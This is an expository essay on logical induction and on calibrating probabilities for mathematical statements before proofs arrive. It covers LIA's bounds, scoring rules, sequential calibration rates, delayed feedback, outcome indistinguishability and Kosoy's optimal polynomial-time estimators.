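A guarantee for a given day would have to come from a particular algorithm. For LIA, a bound of sorts follows from two inequalities in the proof that it works. The firm gains less than $1, and its other members lose at most $2, so the copy of trader k with budget b can never be more than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars ahead. The 90-cent trader needs a budget of only $1 and makes at least 10 cents on every theorem it cashes in, so it can cash in fewer than 60 × 2^k shares.

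The bound is more useful the earlier the trader appears on the list. If the 90-cent trader for some sequence comes first, the bound is 120 shares. If it comes thousandth, the bound is about 6 × 10^302. The designer may choose the order of the list, so LIA can protect a few favoured patterns quite well, but only by protecting all the others less. The bound also counts only the theorems that the trader cashes in, not those that LIA misprices while the trader is waiting for a proof. And it limits how many costly mistakes happen but not when, so the last could come on day one million or day one trillion.

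LIA's early prices can be very poor. On day n it gives probability 0 to every statement that doesn't appear in the orders of the first n traders. Those statements could include "1+1=2", even if the deductive process has already listed it, and both possible outputs of prg(12). The probabilities for prg(12) would then be no better than the proof enumerator's until a trader further down the list placed an order on one of those outputs.

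### Days and computing time

A "day" for LIA can also be extremely long. Garrabrant and colleagues don't give a running time, because it depends on how one lists the traders and the fractions, and they say they aimed for clear results rather than an efficient algorithm. The obvious difficulty is the search for prices. If the firm's orders involve 100 statements and LIA considers only prices in whole cents, there are about 10^200 possible price lists to try. LIA also has no way to direct its computation toward one urgent question. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "a theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical account" of reasoning under logical uncertainty.

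The claim that a logical inductor outpaces deduction compares the inductor's day n with the day on which the deductive process lists a proof, not the computing time that each requires. Suppose LIA needs r(n) steps to complete its first n days. If running tri(n) takes far more than r(n) steps, LIA becomes nearly certain about the range of possible outputs before the run could end on the same machine. Provability induction holds however fast the running time grows, so there are always programs this slow. But if tri(n) takes fewer than r(n) steps, running it would have been quicker. The running time of prg grows only tenfold with each increase in the input, so a person would probably do better to spend eleven and a half days running prg(12) than to start LIA.

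A day in logical induction doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of computation, even though the traders are limited to polynomial time. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, say that polynomial time is "not crucial to the definition". A stricter limit on the traders would give a less capable inductor that could run faster, and a looser limit would do the opposite. A theorem in the post *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* shows that if we keep only certain days of an ordinary logical inductor, spaced further and further apart, and renumber them 1, 2, 3 and so on, we get a logical inductor against traders that may use exponential time. This works because the kept days come so late that a polynomial time limit in the old numbering is at least exponential in the new one. The same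 list of probabilities can therefore belong to a very late day of one inductor and an early day of another.

There must be some trade-off between how long an inductor takes to compute each day's prices and how many days those prices take to converge. Garrabrant and colleagues (2016) suggested quantifying this trade-off as a source of open problems. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, still presents the logical induction criterion without a rate of convergence.

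Levine is interested in logical induction because of programs that can read each other's source code. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A program called FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and two FairBots cooperate with each other. A version with a limited budget searches only proofs of up to k symbols, and if it finds none, it has no other basis for its decision. Levine suggests that an agent facing an unfamiliar program may need some degree of confidence before a proof is available, and that logical induction gives a precise way to update that confidence as proofs arrive.

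This would suit an agent that meets a long series of opponents and can tolerate misjudging the early ones. The criterion gives no guarantee to an agent that has to decide about one opponent within one budget. For the proof-based version, Levine lists as an open problem how large k must be before two copies cooperate, and asks for explicit constants. A user of a logical inductor would similarly need to know how much computation it takes before the price of "this opponent will cooperate" is at all reliable.

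## Calibration on statements not yet proved

Anyone who has to use a probability before the proof arrives will want to know how reliable such probabilities are. A reasoner is calibrated on a batch of statements if, for each probability p it uses, about a fraction p of the statements it assigned p are true. Here p is the probability the reasoner held when its compute budget ran out, and a statement counts as true if the theory eventually proves it and false if the theory eventually disproves it.

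Neither calibration nor eventual correctness implies the other. A reasoner that forever gives 10 percent to each statement "the kth decimal of π is a 7", for k from 1 to 1,000, is well calibrated, because 95 of the statements are true. It should stay calibrated on larger batches, since 7s make up very nearly a tenth of the trillions of decimals computed so far, although nobody has proved that this continues. But it isn't eventually correct, because it still gives each statement 10 percent after somebody has computed the digit.

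The proof enumerator, which assigns probability 0 to every statement it hasn't yet proved, is eventually correct but not calibrated. While prg is still running on some set of inputs, the enumerator assigns 0 to both possible statements about each input's output, and exactly half of these statements are true.

### Sharpness and scoring rules

The 10 percent reasoner doesn't help someone who wants to know about a particular decimal. It lacks sharpness, which for a yes-or-no statement means how close the probability is to 0 or 1. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery point out in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (2007) that sharpness depends only on the forecasts, while calibration also depends on the outcomes.

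Gneiting and colleagues illustrated the difference with a simulation of 10,000 weather forecasts. For each one, the computer drew a number to represent the state of the atmosphere, then drew the outcome from a bell curve centred on that number. One forecaster knew the state of the atmosphere and issued that curve. A "climatological" forecaster ignored it and always issued the same wider curve, which matched the long-run spread of outcomes. A third chose at random among the forecasts of three students, each of whom made a different systematic error. All three forecasters passed the standard test of calibration, which checks whether a tenth of the outcomes fall below the forecasts' 10 percent mark, a fifth below their 20 percent mark, and so on. Gneiting and colleagues therefore recommend looking for the sharpest forecasts among those that are calibrated.

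Gneiting and Katzfuss (2014), in *Probabilistic Forecasting*, write that forecasters should maximize sharpness, subject to calibration, "on the basis of the available information set". This qualification is not enough for logical statements, because the axioms already settle every decidable statement, so the sharpest calibrated forecaster given the axioms is logically omniscient. A fair comparison between limited reasoners must also hold the amount of computation fixed.

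A scoring rule measures calibration and sharpness together by charging a penalty for each probability once the truth is known. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and the truth value, counting true as 1 and false as 0. The log loss is the average of −ln(r), where r is the probability the reasoner gave to what turned out to be the case. Both rules are proper, meaning that a reasoner minimises its expected penalty by reporting what it really believes. If it believes q and reports p, its expected Brier penalty is

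q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²,

which is smallest when p = q. The same equation gives the average penalty on a group of statements that all received probability p, if a fraction q of them are true. The term (p − q)² is then the cost of miscalibration. The term q(1 − q) is small when nearly all the statements in the group are true or nearly all are false, so it favours a reasoner that can separate true statements from false ones.

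### A batch of a thousand claims

Suppose a batch contains 1,000 claims, of which 100 are true. So far, 20 of the true claims have been proved and no false claims have been refuted. The table compares the enumerator with two other reasoners. One assigns every claim the overall base rate of 10 percent. The other accepts the proved claims and assigns each remaining claim the base rate among those that remain.

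| Reasoner | Probability for the 20 proved claims | Probability for the other 980 | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof enumerator | 1 | 0 | 0.080 | infinite |
| Overall base rate | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.090 | 0.325 |
| Proofs plus base rate | 1 | 80/980, about 0.082 | 0.073 | 0.277 |

The overall base rate is perfectly calibrated on this batch but has the worst Brier score because it doesn't use the proofs. The combined reasoner does best on both measures, but its Brier score is less than 0.007 better than the enumerator's. That seems a small improvement for avoiding the enumerator's mistake of assigning probability 0 to 80 true claims.

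The gap is small because the Brier score squares the error in the probability. The enumerator assigns probability 0 to a group in which 8.2 percent of the claims are true, and 0.082² is only 0.0067. The combined reasoner's squared error is lower by about 0.157 on each of the 80 unproved truths, for a total of 12.5, and higher by 0.0067 on each of the 900 falsehoods, for a total of 6. Averaged over 1,000 claims, the net reduction of 6.5 is 0.0065 per claim.

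Whether the difference matters depends on how people use the probabilities. Suppose someone who treats a claim as false earns $1 if it is false and loses $100 if it is true. Someone relying on the enumerator would treat all 980 unproved claims as false, earning $900 and losing $8,000. Someone relying on the combined reasoner would decline every time, because an 8.2 percent chance of losing $100 outweighs the likely gain of $1. Half the Brier score equals the average loss over decisions whose break-even probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The two reasoners recommend different actions only when the break-even probability is below 8.2 percent, which is true of only 8.2 percent of the decisions in that average. A good Brier score is therefore weak evidence that a reasoner will serve an agent well if the agent mostly faces lopsided decisions.

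The log loss has the opposite fault, because it is infinite after a single mistake made with certainty. A reasoner that makes one such mistake therefore scores the same as one that makes 80. If the enumerator gave unproved claims a probability of 0.001 instead of 0, its log loss would be about 0.55, twice that of the combined reasoner.

The combined reasoner needs an estimate of how many of the unproved claims are true. The estimate can be rough, since on this batch assigning those claims any probability between 0 and 16.3 percent gives a better Brier score than assigning them 0. But the reasoner can't base this estimate on the settled claims, because all 20 of them are true. Settled claims aren't a random sample, so they may be a poor guide to the unsettled ones.

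### Calibration in the long run

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors are calibrated in a sense that concerns infinite sequences. Their recurring calibration theorem applies to any sequence of decidable statements φ_1, φ_2, φ_3 and so on that a polynomial-time program can write out. For a range of probabilities from a to b, day i gets a weight of 1 if P_i(φ_i), the probability the reasoner gives φ_i that day, is well inside the range, and 0 if it is outside. Just inside the edges, the weight varies continuously between 0 and 1. The theorem assumes that the weights add up to infinity, so the reasoner never stops using this range. If the weighted fraction of true statements up to day n converges as n grows, its limit lies between a and b. If it doesn't converge, it still returns infinitely often to values arbitrarily close to the range.

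Roughly, if a logical inductor keeps assigning 80 percent probability to statements, and the fraction of those statements that are true converges, it converges to 80 percent. Like provability induction, the theorem places no constraint on the inductor's behaviour during the first billion days.

The condition about convergence is necessary because of sequences like one that Garrabrant and colleagues call clusters. Its statements come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. All the statements in the kth group are the same claim, that a certain digit of π is even. The fast-growing Ackermann function gives the digit's position. The first three positions are 3, 7 and 61. Counting the leading 3 of π, those digits are 4, 2 and 4, so the first 111 statements are all true. The fourth position is too large to write out in full, and nobody has a way to predict the digit.

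A reasoner that can't predict these digits should give each statement 50 percent. On day 111, all the statements to which it has given 50 percent are true. If the fourth digit is odd, the next thousand statements are false, and by day 1,111 only 10 percent of the total are true. If the fifth digit is even, the fraction of true statements climbs to 91 percent by day 11,111. It passes through 50 percent only on days 222 and 2,000. Each new group is about nine times as large as all the earlier groups put together, so one digit always dominates the record. In every group after the first, the fraction of true statements lies between 40 and 60 percent on at most one day in ten, so the reasoner looks badly calibrated almost every day, even though 50 percent is the right probability throughout.

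The record is misleading because its 1,111 statements concern only four digits, so they should not count as 1,111 pieces of evidence. Garrabrant and colleagues reject the idea of correcting for this with the reasoner's conditional probabilities, such as the probability of the 500th statement given the first 499, because people usually want the plain probability of a statement. To recover that from the conditional probabilities, a reasoner would have to combine its judgements for 2^499 possible combinations of earlier answers, and the small errors would swamp the result.

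### Cheating

Calibration is also easy to fake. Garrabrant and colleagues mention a reasoner that gives 80 percent to claims it is sure are true in order to improve the record of its other 80 percent judgements. Suppose it has given 80 percent to 100 doubtful claims, of which only 60 are true. If it also gives 80 percent to 100 claims that it knows to be theorems, 160 of the 200 are true, so it appears perfectly calibrated. Its Brier score is worse than if it had given the theorems 100 percent, because each theorem now adds a squared error of 0.04 instead of 0.

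Research on forecasting has found similar problems with the usual measures of calibration error. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) says that earlier work focused on the incentive to "cancel out" old errors. For example, a forecaster that gave 30 percent to ten claims, six of which turned out true, can make its record look calibrated by giving 30 percent to ten more claims that it knows are false. The paper also shows that U-Calibration, a measure meant to protect people who act on the forecasts, rewards forecasters for exaggerating their uncertainty. In an example from *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024), an honest forecaster's distance from calibration after T forecasts is at least of order √T, while a strategic algorithm's stays within a power of log T.

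A reasoner can get a low calibration error by giving every statement the base rate. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) considers events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. The expected calibration error groups forecasts by their exact value and averages the gap between forecast and frequency, weighting each group by its size. A forecaster that reports the true probabilities almost never repeats a number, so each group contains one event and the average gap is about 0.48. A forecaster that always says 50 percent puts every event in one group, and over 1,000 events the gap is usually 0.01 or 0.02. The same strategy works on the other calibration measures known at the time. Calibration error can help diagnose what is wrong with a reasoner's probabilities, but a proper scoring rule is a safer target.

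Logical inductors have a property that rules out some forms of cheating. The recurring unbiasedness theorem replaces the range from a to b with any rule that assigns each day a weight w_i between 0 and 1. A polynomial-time program must be able to produce the rule, the weights may depend continuously on the prices, and they must add up to infinity. For a sequence of decidable statements that a polynomial-time program can write out, the theorem concerns the weighted average error

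Σ w_i (P_i(φ_i) − t_i) / Σ w_i,

where both sums run up to day n and t_i is 1 if the theory proves φ_i and 0 if it refutes it. This average returns infinitely often to values as close to zero as we like, and if it converges, it converges to zero. Suppose a reasoner mixed sure theorems on odd days with doubtful claims on even days, always at 80 percent, and 60 percent of the doubtful claims were true. A rule that counts only the even days would expose a permanent bias of 20 points, so no logical inductor can behave this way forever. But a mixture that no fast rule can separate would escape detection.

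### When the answers arrive in time

If the reasoner gets feedback quickly enough, its weighted average error converges to zero, even if the truth values follow no stable frequency on the sequence as a whole. Garrabrant and colleagues call this theorem unbiasedness from feedback. It requires the weighting rule to give positive weight only to days in an increasing list f(1), f(2), f(3) and so on, where f(n) > n and a program can compute f(n) in time polynomial in f(n). The days must also be far enough apart that a program can settle the statement of day f(n) in at most a constant multiple of f(n+1) steps.

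Settling the nth statement "prg(n) = 1" takes 10^n squarings, so the list could contain day 10, then day ten billion, then a day whose number has ten billion and one digits. The theorem guarantees that the average error over these days converges to zero, but the third day is already too far off for anyone to reach.

Feedback is much easier to get in ordinary sequence prediction, where the forecaster sees each outcome before making the next forecast. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) studies an idealised predictor in this setting, which combines a vast class of hypotheses and favours those with short descriptions. Philip Dawid showed that a Bayesian predictor is almost surely calibrated if the outcomes follow its own probabilities. Kusum proves that the idealised predictor's weighted average error converges to zero on every sequence, for any computable rule that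 bases the weights on the forecasts, as long as the weights add up to infinity. The proof resembles the arguments about traders. If a bias persisted, a rival that shifted each forecast slightly to correct it would outperform the predictor without limit, which the predictor's construction rules out. However, the predictor relies on an oracle that answers questions about programs that can consult the same oracle, so no ordinary program can implement it. Immediate feedback is also unavailable for prg(12), whose output arrives long after the deadline.

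### Statements that look random

Calibration theorems concern averages, so they don't guarantee a sensible probability for each statement. A stronger result covers sequences that look random to the reasoner. Garrabrant and colleagues call a sequence of decidable statements pseudorandom with frequency p if the weighted fraction of true statements converges to p under every weighting rule that the unbiasedness theorem allows. This means no fast rule can pick out an infinite subset in which the statements are true more or less often than p, even if it uses the reasoner's own probabilities. If a polynomial-time program can write out such a sequence, then P_n(φ_n) tends to p.

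To see why, suppose the price kept falling below p − ε. A trader could buy on those days while limiting how many shares in undecided statements it holds at once. Its choice of days is a weighting rule, so in the long run a fraction p of its shares would pay $1, and it would earn at least ε per share on average. Its profits would grow without limit while its losses stayed bounded, which the logical induction criterion forbids.

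For the program tri, this means that if the statements "tri(n) = 0" are pseudorandom with frequency 1/3, a logical inductor's probability for the nth statement on day n tends to 1/3. If the digits of π at the positions given by the Ackermann function are as unpredictable as they seem, its probability that such a digit is a 7 tends to 10 percent. Unlike the reasoner that always assigns 10 percent, a logical inductor moves to 0 or 1 once the deductive process has settled the digit. However, it combines sensible probabilities before proof with correct ones afterwards only from some unknown day onwards.

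The clusters sequence fails this definition because its frequency of truth never converges. To include it, Garrabrant and colleagues consider only patient weighting rules, which place at most a fixed total weight on the days between n and some much later day f(n). If f grows fast enough, a patient rule can't give a large group more influence than a small one. If the digits are also unpredictable, about half the groups are true under every patient rule, and the stronger version of the theorem implies that the probability on day n tends to 50 percent.

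The idea of judging forecasters on well-separated statements came from earlier work that MIRI describes on predicting the results of large computations from those of smaller ones when feedback can take arbitrarily long. With such delays, even an optimal forecaster's average regret (its shortfall against the best rival in hindsight) may not shrink to zero. An algorithm that compares forecasters on sparse, independent subsequences still converges to the best possible predictions, though with only very weak bounds on how long this takes.

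### Which claims are similar

These results all assume that the statements already come in a sequence or in groups. MIRI describes using base rates as "90% of similar claims have been true, so the base rate is 90%", and adds that part of the problem is deciding which claims are similar. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem.

This problem arises even for the hundred-digit number from the beginning, whose chance of being prime rose from 1 in 230 to 1 in 77 as the class of comparable numbers narrowed. A reasoner that gives every hundred-digit number a 1 in 230 chance is calibrated on the whole class, but that probability is half what it should be for odd numbers and too high for even ones. Narrower classes give better answers. The narrowest contains only the number itself, so the frequency of primes in it is 0 or 1, but finding that frequency means testing whether the number is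 prime, which the reasoner had no time to do.

So it makes sense to require calibration only on classes that the reasoner can recognise within its compute budget. Checking a number's last digit takes very little compute, so a reasoner should take it into account. The unbiasedness theorem has a similar restriction, since the weighting rules that define its classes must run in polynomial time.

Disagreement between two reasoners can also help to find an overlooked class, if they disagree on enough statements. Suppose both are calibrated on every class anyone has tried, but one gives probabilities at least 20 points higher than the other on a large set of statements. Their averages on that set then differ by at least 20 points, so at least one average must be 10 points or more from the true frequency. Once the truth values are known, we can tell which reasoner is wrong, and shifting its average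 on the set to the true frequency can improve its Brier score. The argument doesn't help if the reasoners disagree about only one statement, because the frequency is then 0 or 1 and the more extreme guess may have been lucky.

### Checking before the answers arrive

We can sometimes show that a reasoner is miscalibrated without knowing any truth values. Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, works out how much the logical relations between questions can reveal. The enumerator is an easy case. The true frequencies of "prg(n) = 0" and "prg(n) = 1" must add up to 1, but the enumerator's probabilities for them add up to 0, so its average error over the two sequences must be 1/2, whatever the program prints.

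Kato tested four AI predictors, which answer related questions separately, on two classification data sets. Seven of the eight combinations of predictor and data set passed a pilot stage, and all seven were miscalibrated. The lower bounds on their miscalibration ranged from 0.029 to 0.194.

A reasoner can pass such a test and still be badly calibrated. If it always gives 90 percent to "prg(n) = 1" and 10 percent to "prg(n) = 0", it is coherent on these pairs, but badly calibrated if the two outputs are equally common. A reasoner can also be calibrated without being coherent. In one of Kato's counterexamples, a predictor gives an event A 100 percent whenever A will happen and 0 percent whenever it won't, but always gives 50 percent to "not A". If A happens half the time, both sets of answers are calibrated, even though each pair adds up to 150 or 50 percent.

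The amount of miscalibration that logic can reveal also depends on how the answers are grouped. Kato considers a predictor whose answers for A and "not A" are (0, 1/2), (1, 1/2), (0, 3/4) and (1, 1/4), equally often. Averaging all the answers to each question reveals no error. Grouping the answers to each question by value proves an average error of at least 1/16, and grouping them by the whole pair proves one of at least 3/16. A claim that a reasoner is calibrated is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the grouping.

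### A single conjecture

Suppose a reasoner assigns Goldbach's conjecture a probability of 98 percent. The conjecture is either true or false, so no outcome would show that 98 percent was the right number. The calibration theorems don't cover the conjecture directly, because they require decidable statements. If the conjecture is independent of the axioms, it will never join the proved or refuted statements used to check calibration.

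The method that produced the probability can still be calibrated, meaning that about 98 percent of the conjectures to which it assigns 98 percent are true. Garrabrant and colleagues similarly approach a single claim through sequences of related claims. They would relate "prg(32) = 17" to the sequences "prg(n) = 17", "prg(32) = n" and "prg(n) > n", where n varies. A reasoner that handles all these sequences well has probably learned something about the program, but the theorems don't give a day by which this will improve its answer about input 32.

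Somebody could build a suitable record for "prg(12) = 1". With a budget of one minute, the reasoner sees 0.006 percent of the run before it must answer. A comparable test would use prg(6), which takes one second, and allow the reasoner 60 of its million squarings. Starting from 1,000 different numbers instead of 7 would give 1,000 such questions, and the computer could answer them all in about 17 minutes. If about half the outputs are 1, the record supports the reasoner's 50 percent for prg(12) if it gave 50 percent each time, but nobody should trust its 90 percent for "prg(12) = 1" if it gave 90 percent each time. The comparison assumes that a run a million times longer has no pattern that the shorter runs lack, which the record of short runs can't establish.

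## Guarantees that hold for a fixed amount of computation

A reasoner's record on short runs is evidence about its calibration, but a proof that applied to the available compute budget would be better. Logical induction doesn't provide one, as *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out. Other theories do quantify what a limited reasoner can achieve, but they require conditions such as prompt answers or a stock of solved examples.

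### Calibration whatever the answers are

Sequential calibration is a game of T rounds between a forecaster and an adversary. In each round, the forecaster announces a probability that a claim is true, and the adversary decides whether it is true without seeing the forecast. Each then learns the other's choice. The expected calibration error is the average error per round, and the total error is T times as large. If the forecaster gave 70 percent to 200 claims and 130 of them were true, that group adds |130 − 140| = 10 to the total.

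In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster who randomises can keep the expected total calibration error over T forecasts to order T^(2/3), whatever the adversary does, so the average error shrinks in proportion to 1/T^(1/3). *Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) gives a proof with an explicit bound. For any whole number N, N³ forecasts are enough to bring the expected average error down to 1/N, or 10 percentage points after 1,000 forecasts and 1 point after 1,000,000.

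The proof starts with a forecaster who knows the adversary's strategy and can therefore calculate the chance that each claim will be true. For N = 10, this forecaster rounds the chance to the nearest of 5, 15, 25, ..., 95 percent. Rounding adds at most 5 points to the average error. Random variation in the outcomes adds at most ½√(N/T), which is another 5 points when T = 1,000. A real forecaster doesn't know the adversary's strategy, but von Neumann's minimax theorem makes that knowledge unnecessary. In a finite game where both players may randomise, if a player has a good reply to each of the opponent's strategies, then the player also has a single strategy that is good against all of them.

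The forecaster has to randomise, because an adversary who could predict each forecast would make the claim true whenever the forecast was below 50 percent and false otherwise. Every forecast would then be at least 50 points out. Ji and Gu (2026), in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, credit 1985 work by Oakes and Dawid with the proof that no deterministic forecaster can avoid this. The statement χ, which was true if its own price was below 50 cents, causes the same problem without an adversary. A forecaster that tosses real coins avoids it, since no statement written in advance can depend on how the coins land.

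The theorem doesn't require the claims to be random, so it covers truths of arithmetic, but the forecaster must learn each answer before making its next forecast. The forecaster can also meet the guarantee without reading the claims, by using only the record of past answers, and so without knowing anything about prime numbers or programs. Hart mentions a remedy called calibeating, which he developed with Foster. A calibeating forecaster takes another reasoner's probabilities as input and improves on that reasoner's Brier score by the amount of its calibration error. It can therefore correct the reasoner's miscalibration while preserving the reasoner's success in separating true claims from false ones.

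### How fast the error can fall

The exponent 2/3 comes from balancing two errors. A forecaster restricted to m different probabilities has a rounding error of order T/m and an error of order √(mT) from having too few claims at each probability. Zhang (2026) explains in *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* that the best m is about T^(1/3), which makes both errors of order T^(2/3).

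Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues (2024) were the first to improve on this, in *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration*, by finding a better way for a forecaster to cancel old errors. For example, if too many of the claims given 60 percent have turned out true, the forecaster can give 60 percent to a later claim that has only a 55 percent chance. They turn the problem into a board game in which plus and minus signs mark errors at different probabilities. When a new claim arrives, the forecaster can remove pluses to its right and minuses to its left. A strategy that leaves few signs on the board yields a forecaster with a small calibration error.

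The proof by Dagan and colleagues lowered the exponent by an unspecified amount. In October 2026, Dai and Fishelson's *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* gave the first explicit exponent, 0.662942288. Dagan and colleagues also proved that no forecaster can do better than order T^0.54389, even against an adversary who ignores the forecasts. That is the relevant case for mathematics, where the answers don't depend on anyone's predictions. The table shows the average errors in percentage points. It sets the unknown constants in the two newer results to 1, so only the comparison between columns means much.

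| Result | After 1,000 claims | After 1,000,000 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound, Hart | 10 | 1 |
| Upper bound, Dai and Fishelson | 9.7 | 0.95 |
| Lower bound, Dagan and colleagues | 4.3 | 0.18 |

For a million claims, the improvement matters more in theory than in practice. It also requires a lot of computation. Dagan and colleagues showed only that a suitable forecaster exists. Zhang supplied an algorithm with an exponent below 2/3, which takes on the order of T^(7/2) log T steps. Again assuming a constant of 1, that is about 3 × 10^11 steps for 1,000 claims and 2 × 10^22 for a million. At a billion steps a second, a million claims would take roughly 600,000 years.

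Stronger guarantees are possible with smooth calibration error, which pools forecasts that are close together, whereas the usual measure treats 50 percent and 50.001 percent as unrelated. Ji and Gu proved that the best achievable total smooth calibration error over T claims is of order √T. The method in *An Elementary Predictor Obtaining 2√T+1 Distance to Calibration* (2024) is deterministic and keeps its forecasts within a total distance of 2√T + 1 of a perfectly calibrated sequence. That is an average of at most 6.4 points after 1,000 claims and 0.2 points after a million. The trap for deterministic forecasters no longer works, because when a forecaster hovers around 50 percent, the claims it puts just below that level are true and those just above are false, so the errors offset each other.

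### When proofs arrive late

All of these rates assume that the forecaster sees each answer before the next claim. If answers arrive after a fixed delay, several forecasters can take turns. In *Calibrated Multi-Level Quantile Forecasting* (2025), for example, someone who predicts weekly COVID-19 deaths four weeks ahead makes three more forecasts before learning how the first one turned out. Four forecasters taking turns would each know their last result before their next turn. A delay of 999 claims would require a thousand forecasters. Each would then get only 1,000 of a million claims, and Hart's theorem would guarantee an average error of 10 points instead of 1. *Decision-Relevant Forecast Calibration for Predictive Control* (2026) similarly keeps only non-overlapping windows when it tests forecasts of outcomes that take N steps to unfold, so T observations count as about T/N.

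The delay before a proof arrives is not fixed, and no computable function of the statement bounds it. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016), in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, show the problem this can cause. They use a version of the clusters sequence, with its groups of 1, 10, 100 and so on, in which a fair coin flip replaces each digit. The forecaster sees each flip only after making all its predictions about it. After seven flips it has made 1,111,111 predictions. If these were about separate claims and the answers came promptly, Hart's theorem would guarantee an average error of about 1 point. But the predictions cover only seven separate outcomes, and for seven rounds the theorem requires N = 1, which permits an error of 100 points.

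Comparing forecasters by their total scores doesn't work in this setting either. A sensible forecaster that always assigns the correct probability, 50 percent, has a squared error of 1/4 on every prediction. A gambler who always assigns 100 percent to heads has an error of 0 or 1. If the seventh coin lands heads, the gambler's total is at most 111,111, even if all the earlier coins landed tails, while the sensible forecaster's total is about 277,778. Another gambler, who always bets on tails, takes a similar lead whenever a coin lands tails. So at the end of every group one of the gamblers is far ahead, and a method that follows the best record so far will keep choosing a gambler over the sensible forecaster.

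EvOp, the algorithm that Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor propose, compares two forecasters only on a sparse set of predictions. The forecasters must disagree by some margin on each prediction, and the outcome of the previous prediction in the set must already be known, so each coin counts at most once. EvOp then follows the forecaster whose worst score against any rival is best. If its pool includes a forecaster with the right probabilities for some part of the sequence, EvOp converges to those probabilities on that part.

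The comparisons can take a long time to accumulate. If each answer takes ten times as long as the previous one, a budget of a million steps allows about seven comparisons, and ten more would take ten billion times as long. If some of the computations never finish, there is no bound. The three researchers write that calling their bounds "weak" is an understatement. They also have no reason to expect that EvOp's probabilities for a claim and its negation will add up to 1. Their theorem applies to random outcomes. Extending it to fixed mathematical facts would require a definition of "random as far as a polynomial-time forecaster can tell", which they left as an open problem.

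### Predictions that no small test can refute

Multicalibration requires approximate calibration on every group in a chosen collection at once, for example on odd numbers as well as on all numbers. In the sequential game, this is strictly harder than ordinary calibration. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) proves that just three non-overlapping groups can force an error of order T^(2/3) if the groups may depend on the forecasts as well as the claims.

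Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, approach the same requirement through tests of limited size. Draw a claim i at random and attach an answer to it. The answer is either the real one, o, or a made-up one, õ, which is "true" with the probability that the predictor gives the claim. A test A looks at the claim and the answer and outputs 0 or 1. The predictor is outcome indistinguishable, for a given set of tests and a margin ε, if every test in the set satisfies

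|Pr[A(i, o) = 1] − Pr[A(i, õ) = 1]| ≤ ε.

Dwork and colleagues designed the definition for predictions about people, such as a patient's chance of surviving for five years, but they allow the real answers to be completely determined in advance. In one example, half the answers are certain to be 1 and the other half certain to be 0, and no efficient observer can tell which are which. A predictor that always outputs 50 percent then passes every efficient test. This gives a precise sense, relative to a class of tests, in which 50 percent is the right probability for a fact that logic has already settled.

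Such a predictor can be built by repeated correction, starting from a probability of 50 percent for every claim. Whenever some test can distinguish the real answers from the made-up ones by more than ε, the probabilities are shifted by ε in the direction the test indicates, on the claims where its output depends on the answer. Each shift lowers the average squared error by more than ε². For true-or-false claims, that error starts at 1/4 and can't go below zero, so there can be at most 1/(4ε²) corrections, or 100 when ε = 0.05. Each correction adds one test to the predictor, so with tests of 1,000 logic gates, the predictor needs little more than 100,000 gates. Dwork and colleagues state the general bound as order s/ε² for tests of size s. The bound doesn't depend on how hard the real answers are to compute, so it holds even if each one takes a trillion squarings.

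The bound shows that a small predictor exists, but we still have to find it. The simple method is to try every test on solved claims drawn from the same distribution as the future claims. When the tests are all the circuits of 1,000 gates, there are far too many to try. A weaker guarantee that covers only a short, explicit list of tests is computationally feasible.

Tests also differ in the information they use. If they use only the claim, the answer and the predictor's probability for that claim, outcome indistinguishability is essentially equivalent to multicalibration. Such tests can't detect that the predictor gives 80 percent to both a claim and its negation, because they never compare the two probabilities. A test that can query the predictor about other claims can detect this by selecting claims whose probability, added to that of the negation, is well over 100 percent. If claims and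 their negations are equally likely to come up, half the claims in that group are true, but their average probability is well over 50 percent.

This extra power makes the predictor much larger. Every correction now needs a copy of the current predictor for each query in the test, so with two queries per test the size doubles each time, and 100 corrections multiply it by about 10^30. Dwork and colleagues give evidence that this growth is partly unavoidable. A quick test can use the predictor's answers to easy problems to check its answers to slightly harder ones, then use those to check harder ones still. To pass, the predictor has to solve problems much harder than any of the tests could solve alone. A full check for coherence might therefore take more computation than a limited reasoner has, even when each check takes little.

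### The best estimate that a fast program can give

A predictor can pass a fixed list of tests and still be less accurate than some other program of similar speed. Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, sets a standard that rules this out. The motivating example is a bet on whether the number on a licence plate, 7614829, is prime. Because the number is odd and not divisible by 3 or 5, Kosoy estimates the probability at 22 percent. More computation would have changed the estimate many times. After finding no factor among the primes up to 269, a sensible reasoner would have reached about 63 percent, and the next division would have shown that 271 is a factor.

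Kosoy considers questions of growing size k, with a probability distribution over the questions of each size. An estimator that runs in time polynomial in k is optimal if, for every polynomial-time rival,

its average squared error ≤ the rival's average squared error + ε(k),

where ε(k) must shrink faster than any fixed power of 1/k in the strictest version. Such an estimator is also calibrated. If its estimates fall between a and b on at least some fixed share of the questions, the fraction of those questions whose answer is yes lies between a and b, up to an error of order √ε(k).

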